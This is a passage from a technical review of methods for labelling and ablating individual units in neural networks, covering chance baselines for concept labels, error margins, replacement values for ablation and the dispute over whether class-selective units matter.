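M is the number of units in the layer, n₀ is the number removed when accuracy reaches chance, and M − n₀ʳ is the number remaining when accuracy peaks. In a layer of 512 units, if accuracy reaches chance after 50 removals and peaks when 40 units remain, ζ is 90/1,024, or about 0.09. A low value means the class depends on few units.

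ζ, which measures the size of the group of units a network relies on for each class, rose as the share of random labels grew. A network can therefore fit its training images almost perfectly without relying on a small group of units for each class, and the concentration in normal networks reflects something that the images of a class share. ζ does not measure what the units in the group detect.

As a control, the researcher runs the same labelling method, with the same images and cut-offs, on an untrained copy of the network with random weights. If 600 of 2,048 units pass a test in the trained network and 240 pass in the untrained one, a pass is much weaker evidence of learning than the count of 600 alone would suggest. This control would be especially useful for the counts of suppressed units that Hesse and colleagues reported.

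*Quantitative Effectiveness Assessment and Role Categorization of Individual Units in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021), also by Zhao and Zhang, follows a measure called feature entropy from the start of training. The method treats a unit's grid of 14 by 14 values as a table of links between 14 points, so that a high value in row 3, column 9 links points 3 and 9. It adds the links from the highest value downwards and records how many it takes before they enclose a gap. The entropy describes how much this number, x, varies across images of one class:

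H = −Σ P(x) log P(x)

The entropy H is 0 if every image gives the same number, and log 4 ≈ 1.39 if the images are spread evenly over four numbers. In a network trained on ImageNet, the average entropy started high, fell steeply during the first pass through the training data and then declined slowly, much as the loss did.

This is evidence that training makes the spatial pattern of a unit's activations more regular. The regularity is harder to relate to the image's content, because the method merges row 3, column 9 with row 9, column 3, which may be at opposite ends of the picture. A lower average also does not show which units detect a concept.

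**Random directions and rotated axes.** A layer might carry plenty of information about cars without any single unit being special. To test this, one multiplies the layer's activations a by a rotation matrix Q and adjusts the next layer's weights W to compensate:

a′ = Qa  W′ = WQᵀ  W′a′ = WQᵀQa = Wa

The network's output stays exactly the same, but each new axis is a mixture of the old units. Suppose a car gives two units the activations (4, 0) and a dog gives them (0, 4). Rotating by 45 degrees changes these to (2.8, −2.8) for the car and (2.8, 2.8) for the dog. The first axis no longer distinguishes cars from dogs, and the second distinguishes them only by its sign.

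If the original units match concepts much better than rotated axes do, training has aligned concepts with units. If both match equally well, the labels for the units may still be correct, but there is no reason to prefer units to other directions. The comparison has to test the same number of units and rotated directions, since the best of a million random directions may beat the best of 2,048 units by luck. A score that rewards rare high values may also favour the original units whatever they respond to, because rotation mixes many ReLU units, which tends to make the distribution of values closer to a bell curve.

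**New training runs.** Swapping two units in a layer, along with their weights, does not change the network's output, so unit 136 in one trained network need not resemble unit 136 in another. Within one run, units can be followed by number, because a training step changes weights slightly and does not swap units. This is why Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer could follow single units throughout training, although Zhao and Zhang consider doing so meaningless because they believe that training shuffles the units.

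To find a unit's counterpart in another run, researchers can look for the unit whose activations correlate best with it on the same inputs. Picking the best of many candidates can again produce a high correlation by chance. With 100 unrelated images and 2,048 candidates, the best chance correlation is about 0.34, so a match of 0.4 would be unimpressive. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* gives examples of units that recur across runs. Some respond to a particular letter and, more weakly, to tokens that begin with it. One fires almost only when the previous token contains a comma, and others respond according to a token's position in the text.

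A unit that recurs across training runs is unlikely to be an accident, but it may reflect a quirk of their shared data. If boats always appear with water in the training images, every run may produce a water unit that looks like a boat unit. Repeating a whole labelling procedure shows how stable its results are, but totals such as those reported by Sen Sarma and colleagues don't show how many of the same concepts were found each time.

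Testing a unit's label on the images used to choose it can make the label look more accurate than it is, even if the network never saw those images in training. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* computes overlap scores on images that were not used in training, but chooses each unit's best concept from those same scores. It then tests a unit labelled "airplane" as an airplane classifier on ImageNet, whose images and classes are separate from those of the scene collection used in training. This second test is a stronger check of the label. It is also evidence that the unit responds to more than the typical background of an airfield, as long as the two collections don't show airplanes in the same surroundings.

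Outside evidence can come from existing databases as well as from a different collection of images. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) selected 112 of the 352 units in a genomics network and compared the DNA patterns they respond to with a database of known motifs, short patterns to which particular proteins bind. Units in the first layer matched motifs for proteins with known roles in the relevant cell types, such as GATA2 in endoderm. The network had received no information about motifs, so the paper treats these matches as an independent check. However, finding the closest motif in a database is also a search, so some matches could arise by chance. The agreement would be stronger evidence if the 240 unselected units, or scrambled versions of the patterns, matched less well.

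### Labels that fit random activity

Methods based on overlap always return a best label, even for a unit that is active at random places. Suppose a unit marks a fraction m of all pixels, a concept covers a fraction c, and the two are unrelated. They then overlap on a fraction mc of the pixels, so the expected score is

IoU = mc / (m + c − mc)

| Unit marks | Concept covers 5% | Concept covers 30% | Concept covers 80% |
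|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% of pixels | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 20% of pixels | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.19 |

Network Dissection marks only the top 0.5% of a unit's activations, so its cut-off of 0.04 is about eight times what random activity would score on average, although a small or rare concept can still score higher by luck. For a unit that marks 20% of all pixels, the same cut-off does not rule out chance. The table also shows that the largest concept scores highest when activity is random, so many unrelated units would share a default label such as "building" or "sky". Joining concepts with OR makes the label cover more pixels, which raises the score without describing the unit any better.

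*Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* divides a unit's non-zero activations into clusters, from lowest to highest, and searches for the best logical formula for each, to avoid calling a unit uninterpretable when it has a clear meaning at lower activations. The paper reports that changing the threshold favours some categories of label over others, and that some activations are "unspecialized". Methods that look beyond the highest activations need a separate chance score for each range, either from the formula above or from an untrained network, because a lower range can easily cover more of the image than the top 0.5%.

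La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco warn that longer formulas can artificially raise the IoU, and they recommend reporting several other measures with it. Two of these, detection accuracy and activation coverage, are recall and precision counted in pixels. For random activity, detection accuracy is about m, the fraction of pixels where the unit is active, and activation coverage is about c, the fraction the formula covers. A formula that covers 80% of all pixels would therefore have an activation coverage of about 0.8 even for a unit that is active at random, which looks impressive unless the reader knows how much area the formula covers.

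A third measure, label masking, hides everything in the image except the labelled region and compares the unit's activations there with the original ones. This could reveal that an "airplane" unit depends on the sky around the airplane. But the comparison uses cosine similarity, which ignores the overall strength of the activations. If hiding the sky reduced them all to a tenth of their original values, the score would still be 1, the maximum. Comparing the average size of the activations before and after masking would show the drop.

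### Putting an error margin on a label

Researchers can report how often a unit fires without the concept, as well as whether its label passes a test. Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler (2024) did this in *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* for the 64 units in the last hidden layer of a scene classifier. They had already labelled the units by Concept Induction, the method that Sen Sarma and colleagues later used. For each label, they collected Google images with and without the concept, then counted how many activated the unit above 0, 20, 40 and 60% of its highest activation. Their error margin is the share of images without the concept that activate the unit above a given threshold.

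The threshold makes a large difference. Unit 43, labelled "central reservation" (the strip between the two sides of a road), was active on 95.5% of the images that showed one and 85.0% of the images that did not. The second figure fell to 58.0% at the 20% threshold, 19.7% at 40% and 2.9% at 60%. A higher threshold also excludes some images with the concept, so an error margin is only informative alongside the recall at the same threshold.

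Dalal and colleagues misinterpret the margin as a limit on the share of detections that are wrong. For the "buffet" unit, 12.4% of images without a buffet exceeded the 20% threshold, and they write that if this figure holds up, at most about 12.4% of the unit's detections are wrong. But the margin is a share of the images without a buffet, so the share of wrong detections also depends on how rare buffets are, as it did with the concept for the Monarch unit. If 1 image in 100 shows a buffet and the unit catches every one, 92% of its detections are wrong.

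Requiring several units to fire together reduces false alarms. For "skyscraper", the table counts an image only if all the units listed are active:

| Units | Skyscraper images, above 0 | Other images, above 0 | Other images, above 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 99.4% | 54.9% | 21.9% |
| 22 and 63 | 96.9% | 36.4% | 5.5% |
| 22, 54 and 63 | 95.4% | 29.1% | 3.0% |
| 22, 26, 54 and 63 | 80.6% | 13.1% | 0.9% |

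The three units often give false alarms on the same images. All three exceed the 20% threshold on 3.0% of the other images, compared with the 1.2% expected if their false alarms were independent. Several units can also be combined in many ways, so a combination picked as the best from these figures will look better than it is.

To see whether the margins hold elsewhere, the researchers measured them again on 1,050 images from ADE20K, the collection from which they had derived the labels. They paid people to add missing annotations, because an unmarked building would otherwise count as a false alarm. The table shows the share of images without the concept that exceeded the threshold:

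| Label | 20%: Google | 20%: ADE20K | 40%: Google | 40%: ADE20K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building (two units) | 12.3% | 5.2% | 2.3% | 1.5% |
| Central reservation | 58.0% | 34.3% | 19.7% | 14.9% |
| Faucet and flusher | 37.9% | 30.6% | 12.1% | 11.1% |
| Buffet | 12.4% | 25.8% | 3.7% | 9.5% |
| Crosswalk | 6.8% | 16.4% | 1.5% | 9.8% |

Three of these margins held, but the rates for buffets and crosswalks were more than twice as high as predicted. A margin measured on one collection can therefore be far too low on another.

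Dalal and colleagues draw a more positive conclusion from 132 significance tests, covering 33 labels at four thresholds each. In 72 of the tests, non-target activation was significantly lower on ADE20K. They mention no correction for multiple tests, but chance alone would produce only about 7 such results, so most of the 72 probably reflect real differences. The other 60 results are harder to interpret, because the test detects only decreases and a margin that was exactly right would also fail it.

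They then ran a second test on only the confirmed results and found an overall decrease, with a p-value of about 0.0000006. This test is circular because the first test had selected those results for showing a decrease. Even if the two collections did not differ, about 7 of the 132 tests would be significant by chance. All 7 would probably show a decrease, and a second test on them would give a p-value of 1/2⁷, or about 0.008. A valid overall test would have to use all 132 results, including those for buffets and crosswalks.

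### Units that help only on the training images

A unit can appear specialised because it recognises images that the network saw in training. *Role Taxonomy of Units in Deep Neural Networks* (2024) sorts units into four types by how they behave on training and test images, and reports that the proportions of the types are highly associated with how well a network generalises to new images. Zhao and Zhang had already described four such types in their paper on feature entropy:

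| | Helps on test images | Does not help on test images |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps on training images** | core unit | overfitted unit |
| **Does not help on training images** | generalising unit | confusing unit |

Researchers examined a late layer of 512 units in four VGG16 networks, using a single ImageNet class, the hognose snake. They ranked the units on 100 training images by feature entropy and by the share of images on which the unit produced a measurable pattern. Starting with all units off, they switched them on one at a time, most important first, and tracked accuracy on training and test images. Core units come first and raise both. When overfitted units follow, training accuracy keeps rising but test accuracy falls. Generalising units have the opposite effect, and confusing units improve neither.

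The first network, a standard pretrained one, had an accuracy of 58% on training images and 46% on test images. Its best 18 units were enough to reach peak performance, which exceeded that of the full layer. A second network needed 60 units to reach its peak, although the first 20 contributed most of the gain. The other two were badly overfitted, with accuracies of 77% and 95% on training images but 22% and 10% on test images. In both, test performance dropped sharply when units beyond the core ones were added, while training performance kept improving.

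These patterns fit the idea that overfitted networks have more overfitted units, but four networks and one class are weak evidence. Zhao and Zhang's CIFAR-100 experiments better support a link between unit roles and generalisation. They trained 80 networks with different settings and amounts of label noise, and predicted the gap between training and test accuracy from ζ and a related measure. On the 72 networks used to fit the formula, the correlation between predicted and actual gaps was 0.979. The squared errors for the other eight added up to 0.023, a typical error of about 5 percentage points. They based these predictions on how concentrated the active units were, not on the proportions of the four types.

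The types have several weaknesses as labels for single units. Units that are "confusing" for hognose snakes may be "core" for other classes, so each type describes a unit's relation to a class. The order in which units are switched on also matters, because a unit's apparent contribution depends on which others are already on. And since accuracy is measured only on snake images, a network that labelled every image "hognose snake" would score well. When the researchers removed 96% of the pretrained network's units, starting with the least important, accuracy rose from 58% to 92%. The remaining units may be very good at recognising snakes, or the network may have lost the evidence for every other class. Testing the reduced network on other classes would show how many of its snake answers are wrong.

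Chance is a particular problem for generalising units. Zhao and Zhang say that such units are unlikely to appear, because training never uses the test images. ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so if these are the test images, a single image changes a class's accuracy by 2 percentage points. With 512 units, some will seem to help by luck. One could check for this by choosing the generalising units on half of the test images and seeing whether they still help on the other half.

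The ranking was fairly stable. The researchers drew 100 random sets from the same 1,000 snake photographs and ranked the units separately for each set. With 100 images per set, the top units agreed more than 90% with the ranking from all 1,000. Two sets of this size share only about ten images on average, so the agreement is not simply due to overlap. But all the sets came from the training images of one network, so the result is only weak evidence about new images or new training runs.

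### A minimum set of controls

Few studies can afford every comparison, and a claim about one unit needs fewer than a claim that a layer is full of specialists. The following controls cover the most common errors:

- Count every combination of unit, concept, threshold and formula that was tried, and either correct for the total or repeat the entire search on shuffled labels.
- Run the same method on an untrained copy of the network and report how many units pass there.
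- Choose the label and threshold on one set of images, then report the size of the effect on another, including labels that fail.
- Check that the score drops when the label is made too broad or too narrow. Only five of the 18 measures that Oikarinen and colleagues tested did this reliably, and a measure that ignores wrong labels is also a poor way to compare a unit with a null model.
- Retrain the network at least once before claiming that this kind of network develops a certain kind of unit.
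- Compare the units with the same number of rotated axes before claiming that concepts belong to single units and not just to the layer.
- Show some randomly chosen units next to the best examples, and state how the examples were chosen.

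## Removing units to see whether their role matters

A label can pass all these controls even if the network hardly uses the unit it describes. Researchers test for this with ablation, which means replacing the unit's activation with a value that does not depend on the input, running the test images through the network again, and comparing the results. They usually leave all the weights unchanged, because retraining would let other units compensate for the missing one. The result also depends on the replacement value and the outcome measured.

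### Choosing a replacement value

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) compares several kinds of replacement:

- Zero ablation sets the activation to zero on every input.
- Mean ablation uses the unit's average over a reference set.
- Resample ablation uses the unit's value on another, randomly chosen input.
- Counterfactual ablation uses its value on a matched input that differs in one relevant respect.
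- Optimal ablation uses the constant that gives the lowest loss.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a removed unit. According to *Circuit Breaking* (2023), zero can be so unusual for a component that it acts as a strong signal to later ones, whereas the average is the best guess at an unknown value. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found setting components to zero too aggressive for transformers, because more components had to stay in the model to keep its performance.

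*On the importance of single directions for generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) found the opposite in image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Setting units to their averages did more damage than setting them to zero. This may be because a selective ReLU unit is close to zero for most images and seldom takes its average value. Unit A in the invented table is at 0.3 or below for everything except cars, but its overall average is 1.40. Setting it to 1.40 would give the network weak evidence of a car in every picture.

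Some researchers set a unit's incoming weights and bias to zero instead. In a plain ReLU layer, this also makes the activation zero. But if a normalisation step follows the weighted sum, the activation can be a nonzero constant.

### Why zero misleads for a negative detector

The "not B" unit described earlier outputs 2 when B is absent and 0 when B is present. Let B be a spaniel, and suppose a network has to tell setters from spaniels using only this unit and a signal c that both breeds produce equally:

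setter score = c + unit  spaniel score = c + 1

The intact network is always right. If nine in ten test photographs show setters, the unit's average is 1.8. The table gives the accuracy after each replacement.

| Replacement | Value | Setters | Spaniels | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 or 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Zero | 0 | 0% | 100% | 10% |
| Average | 1.8 | 100% | 0% | 90% |
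| Random photograph | 2 (90%) or 0 (10%) | 90% | 10% | 82% |

All three replacements remove the same information, since the network can no longer tell the breeds apart. Balanced accuracy, the average of the two class accuracies, is 50% in each case, no better than guessing. But replacing the unit's activation with zero has the same effect on the next layer as a spaniel in the picture, so the network calls every dog a spaniel. A researcher who saw only the damage to setters would probably conclude that the unit detects setters.

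Zero is a suitable replacement value for a concept detector because it is close to the detector's resting value. If the unit output 2 for spaniels and 0 otherwise, with the weights adjusted to match, zero would mean "no spaniel" and ablation would hurt performance on spaniels. For unit B in the invented table, the resting value of 1.5 would be a more neutral replacement than zero. The "A and not B" unit that Hesse and colleagues use as their basic construction is harder to test. It outputs zero both when A is missing and when B is present, so zero ablation on an image of A could imitate either removing A or adding B.

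### Replacement values on one scale

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all replacement values on a single scale. They pair each input with a partner from the opposite class and calculate

λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

where v is the replacement value, m is the midpoint between the unit's values on the two inputs, and Δ is the partner's value minus the input's own. A dose of 1 leaves the unit unchanged, 0 removes the difference between the classes, and −1 gives the unit its partner's value.

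For a setter photograph paired with a spaniel photograph, the "not B" unit has m = 1 and Δ = −2. Zero ablation is then a dose of −1, which completely reverses the signal, while replacing the activation with the average of 1.8 is a dose of 0.8, which barely changes it. For the spaniel photograph, Δ = 2, so zero ablation is a dose of 1, which changes nothing, and the average is a dose of −0.8, which nearly reverses the signal. The same ablation method can therefore reverse the signal in one image and leave it unchanged in another, and only setting the unit to the midpoint removes it from both.

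Ahmad and colleagues applied this to four language models that judged statements true or false. They singled out one unit in Llama-3-8B and two each in versions of Gemma, Qwen and Mistral. When they gave these units their partners' values, the margin for the correct answer fell by 52.7 to 56.6%. They conclude that one or two units account for more than half of the effect. But the swap reverses the signal, so if these units alone determined the answer, the margin would become its own negative, a fall of 200%. On that scale their share is about 26 to 28%, which is still a large share for one or two units among the hundreds of thousands in each model.

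### How redundancy hides an effect

Suppose two units each output 1 for a car, and the network classifies an image as a car if their sum is at least 1. Removing either unit alone doesn't change the classification, but removing both stops the network from recognising cars. Someone who tested the units one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither matters.

Some training methods encourage this kind of duplication. Dropout switches off random units during training, and Morcos and colleagues suggest that a network can withstand this by copying information to just enough other units. They used dropout to train networks on digits with random labels, which a network can only memorise. When they then removed units from the trained networks, accuracy fell little until the share removed passed the dropout fraction, and then fell quickly.

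Later parts of a language model can also appear to compensate for a removed component. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that removing one attention layer, which moves information between tokens, increased the effect of another. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found such compensation in many later layers, though it was imperfect and noisy. According to the paper, this compensation can hide the importance of components that appear critical by other measures.

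Ahmad and colleagues argue that no backup switches on. They found later units that already work against the correct answer in the intact model, in proportion to the signal they receive. When the signal weakens, their opposition weakens too:

E(λ) = own + γλ

E is the later unit's contribution to the correct answer, "own" is its baseline, and γ is a fixed slope. With a baseline of 1 and a slope of −2, the unit contributes −1 in the intact model, 1 when the signal is removed and 3 when it is reversed. To a researcher who compares only the intact and ablated models, the unit seems to compensate for the ablation.

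Of the 81 later units and similar directions the researchers tested, 52 had reliably negative slopes and 16 had positive ones. Lines fitted to the results at three doses also predicted the results at two doses in between fairly well. But the researchers chose directions whose outputs affect words for true or false, so the proportions may be different elsewhere. Most of the evidence also comes from one task.

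### The dispute over selective units

Morcos and colleagues asked whether units that strongly prefer one class matter more. They measured selectivity as CCMAS for each unit's preferred class, removed units one at a time and recorded the rise in loss on test images. In a small network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and the rise in loss was 0.095. In an 11-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to raise the loss less. This negative correlation came mostly from early layers. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, removing selective units again did no more damage than removing others.

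They concluded that a unit's selectivity is a poor guide to its importance and that selective units might even be harmful. They also warned that methods that look for a unit's preferred input may be misleading. They acknowledged that they had not measured selectivity for anything smaller than a class, such as a texture or an object part.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues, including some of the researchers behind Network Dissection, replied in the same year with *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018). They removed units from AlexNet and ResNet-18 and measured the accuracy for each class separately. One unit in an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of scene responds to beds. Without it, overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23% for youth hostels and 15% for bedrooms. Removing a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy for the waterfall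 class by 50%. A drop of 23 percentage points in one of 365 equally large classes lowers overall accuracy by only 0.06 points, so it is hard to detect from overall accuracy alone.

For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowers accuracy on at least one class by over 10%. Some drop is expected by chance when looking at the worst-hit of 365 classes. Suppose removing a unit changes whether the answer is right for a random 4% of images, half of them for the better. With 200 test images per class, as in the scene collection, the worst-hit class would lose about 4 points by chance. With ImageNet's 50 images per class and 1,000 classes, it would lose about 9. The drops for beds and waterfalls are far larger than these chance drops, but someone who finds a 10-point drop on ImageNet should check it on new images.

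Two other results make it unlikely that the overall pattern is due to chance. Removing units did more damage to particular classes than removing the same number of randomly rotated directions. A simple classifier, given only how strongly each unit preferred each class, could also predict which class the unit's removal would hurt most. It was right for 38% of units in networks it had not seen, compared with 0.3% for guessing.

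*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* tested which units a scene classifier relies on to recognise a given class. The researchers ranked the 512 units in the last convolutional layer by how much accuracy on the class fell when each was set to zero. They ranked the units on training images and measured the effect of removing them on other images. For ski resorts, the top four units detect snow, mountains, houses and trees. The table gives balanced accuracy for telling ski resorts from all other scenes.

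| Units removed | Ski resorts | All 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important | 64.0% | not given |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Guessing would score 50% in the ski-resort column and 0.27% in the last column. If the network almost never mistakes another scene for a ski resort, these figures imply it recognised 63% of ski resorts at first and only 7% without the top 20 units. Across all classes, balanced accuracy averaged 53.0% after removing each class's own top 20 units.

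The 20 units also help the network recognise classes other than ski resorts, as one would expect of detectors for snow and trees. Removing them lowered the accuracy over all classes by 0.7 points. A complete failure on ski resorts would account for at most 0.27 points of that, so most of the loss was in other classes.

These studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest:

| Study | Outcome | Finding |
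|---|---|---|
| Morcos and colleagues | loss over all classes | selective units matter no more, or less |
| Zhou and colleagues | accuracy over all classes | selective units matter less |
| Zhou and colleagues | accuracy on the worst-hit class | selective units matter more |
| *Understanding the Role of Individual Units* | accuracy on a chosen class | a few units account for most of it |

Morcos and Zhou agree where they measured performance over all classes, but they disagree about whether a unit that is vital to one of 365 classes counts as important. The 2020 study does not settle this, because it ranked units by how much damage their removal caused and did not test whether selectivity predicts that damage.

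Part of the dispute also arises because "selective" can mean responding mainly to one concept or mainly to one class. A perfect snow detector helps with several kinds of scene, so it doesn't strongly prefer any single class. In the 2020 study, units important to many classes matched concepts better than units important to one class or none. A unit can therefore be a good concept detector and still have low class selectivity.

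Removing several units at once can also change the result. According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), Amjad and colleagues confirmed Morcos's finding for single units in 2018, but their tests on groups of units suggested that selectivity is mildly beneficial.

### Training with a penalty on selectivity

Ablation shows what happens when a trained network loses a unit it had come to rely on. It cannot show whether the network needed to develop such units at all. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, therefore changed the training:

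loss = classification loss − α × average selectivity

A negative α penalises selectivity and a positive α rewards it. ResNet-18 was trained on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, 20 times at each value of α. In the table, I use "ratio" to mean how much more strongly a unit with average selectivity would respond to its preferred class than to the other classes.

| α | Average selectivity | Ratio | Test accuracy |
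|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35 | 2.1 | 51.6% |
| −1 | 0.22 | 1.6 | 53.6% |
| −3 | 0.12 | 1.3 | not significantly different from α = 0 |

Stronger penalties on selectivity reduced accuracy. In a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, selectivity could be reduced about 2.5-fold with no loss of accuracy, and about 20-fold with a loss of 2 percentage points. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy even at the smallest setting, and at α = 5 ResNet-18's accuracy fell to about 25%.

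Despite the penalty, a network might remain selective for a class by spreading that selectivity over several units. Leavitt and Morcos checked for this by searching for the weighted combinations of units with the highest selectivity. The selectivity of these combinations also fell as the penalty grew, although it hardly changed in the last two convolutional layers.

The experiment is strong evidence that these classifiers can work without much class selectivity in single units. But a network trained under a penalty may solve the task differently from an ordinary one, so ordinary networks may still use their selective units. The penalty also targets class selectivity, so the experiment provides little evidence about detectors for snow or wheels.

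### Class-selective units early in training

If networks can do without selective units, why do they develop them? Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, tracked selectivity in ResNet-50 over 90 epochs (passes through the ImageNet training images). Selectivity rose sharply in the first epoch, then fell within a few epochs in the early and middle layers but stayed high in the last group of layers.

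They removed units at different points in training, either the most selective first or in random order. In most of the early and middle layers, removing selective units did more damage in the first epochs than later, but even in those epochs removing random units did more. In the last group of layers, removing selective units did more damage than removing random ones throughout training. Morcos and colleagues had found no relationship in late layers between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it, but they removed single units, and redundancy may have hidden an effect that appears when many are removed at once.

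Ranadive and colleagues then penalised selectivity in the early and middle layers, with α = −20. Starting the penalty at epoch 0 lowered accuracy throughout training, but starting it between epochs 1 and 5 had hardly any effect. When they switched off an early penalty after a few epochs, the network took more than 20 epochs to recover. Rewarding selectivity early on did not help. They conclude that selective units in early and middle layers are remnants of a brief phase in which the network needs them, perhaps because later layers use them as a crude shortcut to the answer.

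The timing effect is clear, but its cause is less certain. A network that guesses at random among 1,000 classes has a classification loss of about 6.9, and at α = −20 an average selectivity of 0.35 adds another 7. Such a strong penalty may disturb an untrained network whatever property it targets. Applying an equally strong penalty to an unrelated property, also from epoch 0, would help to show whether the effect comes from selectivity or from the strength of the penalty.

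### Activation, selectivity and damage compared

Meyes, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2020), in *Under the Hood of Neural Networks*, compared three possible signs of a unit's importance: how strongly it activates for a class, how selective it is, and how much its removal changes accuracy. They trained three small networks on digits, Japanese characters and pictures of clothing. To measure whether a removal mainly affects one class, they used

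(Δ_max − Δ_rest) / (Δ_max + Δ_rest)

where Δ_max is the largest change in accuracy for any class and Δ_rest is the average change for the others.

Meyes and colleagues arranged the units on a map so that units with similar activations lay close together, then coloured the map by each measure and found that the patterns differed. The units most selective for a class were not always the most active for it, and neither selectivity nor activity reliably predicted which units would affect the class when removed. Removing some units even improved accuracy. They conclude that none of the three measures is sufficient alone.

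Their evidence comes mainly from comparing coloured maps by eye, and the formula can give very large values when removal helps some classes and harms others. Changes of 2 and −1.9 points give 3.9/0.1 = 39, whereas changes of 2 and 0 give 1. The conclusion still fits the larger studies, in which the relationship between selectivity and damage depended on the outcome. Meyes and colleagues add that damage from removing one unit does not show whether the unit is important by itself or as part of an important path.

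### Recent studies of groups of units

Many recent ablation studies remove a group of units and compare the effect with that of removing random groups. *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) identified units linked to particular cultures in three language models. Removing them raised perplexity mainly on text about the matching culture, while removing random units had a negligible effect. This specific damage is better evidence that the units are tied to those cultures than a general loss of performance would be.

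*What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) removed 26 units shared between classical music and jazz from an audio model. This affected classification more than removing random units did, and accuracy improved for country and pop. The paper suggests that the model had relied too much on these units. Lowering the scores for jazz makes the model more likely to choose any other genre, so the improvement does not show that the units are negative detectors for country or pop.

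The choice of outcome measure can determine whether a group of units seems to matter. *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2025) studied models that describe pictures in words, measuring perplexity and a score for how well the description fits the picture. Removing a few units from the language part ruined both. In the Q-Former, which connects the vision part to the language part, removing 0.33 to 1.63% of 9,216 units, or about 30 to 150, ruined the fit but barely changed perplexity.

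Perplexity can also exaggerate the effect of removing units. It is the exponential of the average loss per token, which makes it sensitive to local disruptions, and *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) uses it partly for that reason. If 100 tokens have an average loss of 2, the perplexity is 7.4. If the loss on one of them rises by 20, the average becomes 2.2 and the perplexity rises by 22%, to 9.0.

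### What removing a weak unit can show

Rescaling a ReLU unit's weights changes its dormancy and GraMa scores but not the effect of setting the unit to zero. If removing a low-activation unit does as much damage as removing an ordinary one, its activations were small only because of how its weights were scaled.

Finding no damage after removing a unit is harder to interpret than finding damage, because the removal may raise the loss on half of the images and lower it equally on the other half, leaving the average unchanged. Recording the size of the change on each image as well would reveal this.

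The test may also be too small to detect a unit's effect. If removing a unit doesn't change the network's answer for any of a class's 50 images, the true rate of changed answers could still be as high as 5.8%, at the 95% confidence level. A unit that matters for one image in 10,000 would affect only about five images in the ImageNet validation set.

Weak components may matter only as a group. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) removed single weights from image classifiers. In large networks the changes in accuracy were close to noise, yet low-weight elements were important collectively. The paper notes that its results concern weights and may not carry over to whole units. The equivalent test for units is to remove all the weak ones in a layer and compare the drop in accuracy with the drop from removing the same number of random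 units.

A unit that contributes nothing at one point in training may matter later. To test this, a researcher can hold the unit at zero from a checkpoint onwards, continue training, and compare the final network with networks trained with other units held at zero. Even if the network performs worse than the others, the test doesn't show what the unit would have learned to detect.

### Matching the intervention to the role

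Each claim in the table needs a comparison with random units or unrelated concepts. A unit's "resting value" is its usual activation when the concept is absent.

| Role | Intervention | Result that supports it | Result that counts against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept detector: response | add or erase the concept in the input | activation rises or falls with the concept | the background or a look-alike has the same effect |
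| Concept detector: use | on images with the concept, set the unit to its resting value | damage falls mainly on classes that involve the concept | no specific damage, even after removing units that carry the same information |
| Negative detector: response | paste the concept into images that activate the unit | activation falls more than with other objects | any object lowers it equally |
| Negative detector: use | on images with the concept, raise the unit to its resting value; on others, lower it to its suppressed value | the network overlooks the concept, then responds as if it were present | neither change affects answers related to the concept |
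| Weak unit that is small only in scale | set it to zero or its average | as much damage as from an ordinary unit | little damage, alone or in a group |
| Weak unit that training is still recruiting | hold it at zero for the rest of training | the final network is worse than after holding other weak units at zero | no difference over several runs |
| Weak unit that the network does not need | remove all such units together, then continue training | no loss on any class, including rare inputs | a loss on some class or later in training |
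| Dead unit | test more inputs, including rare ones | it outputs zero every time | it fires on any input |
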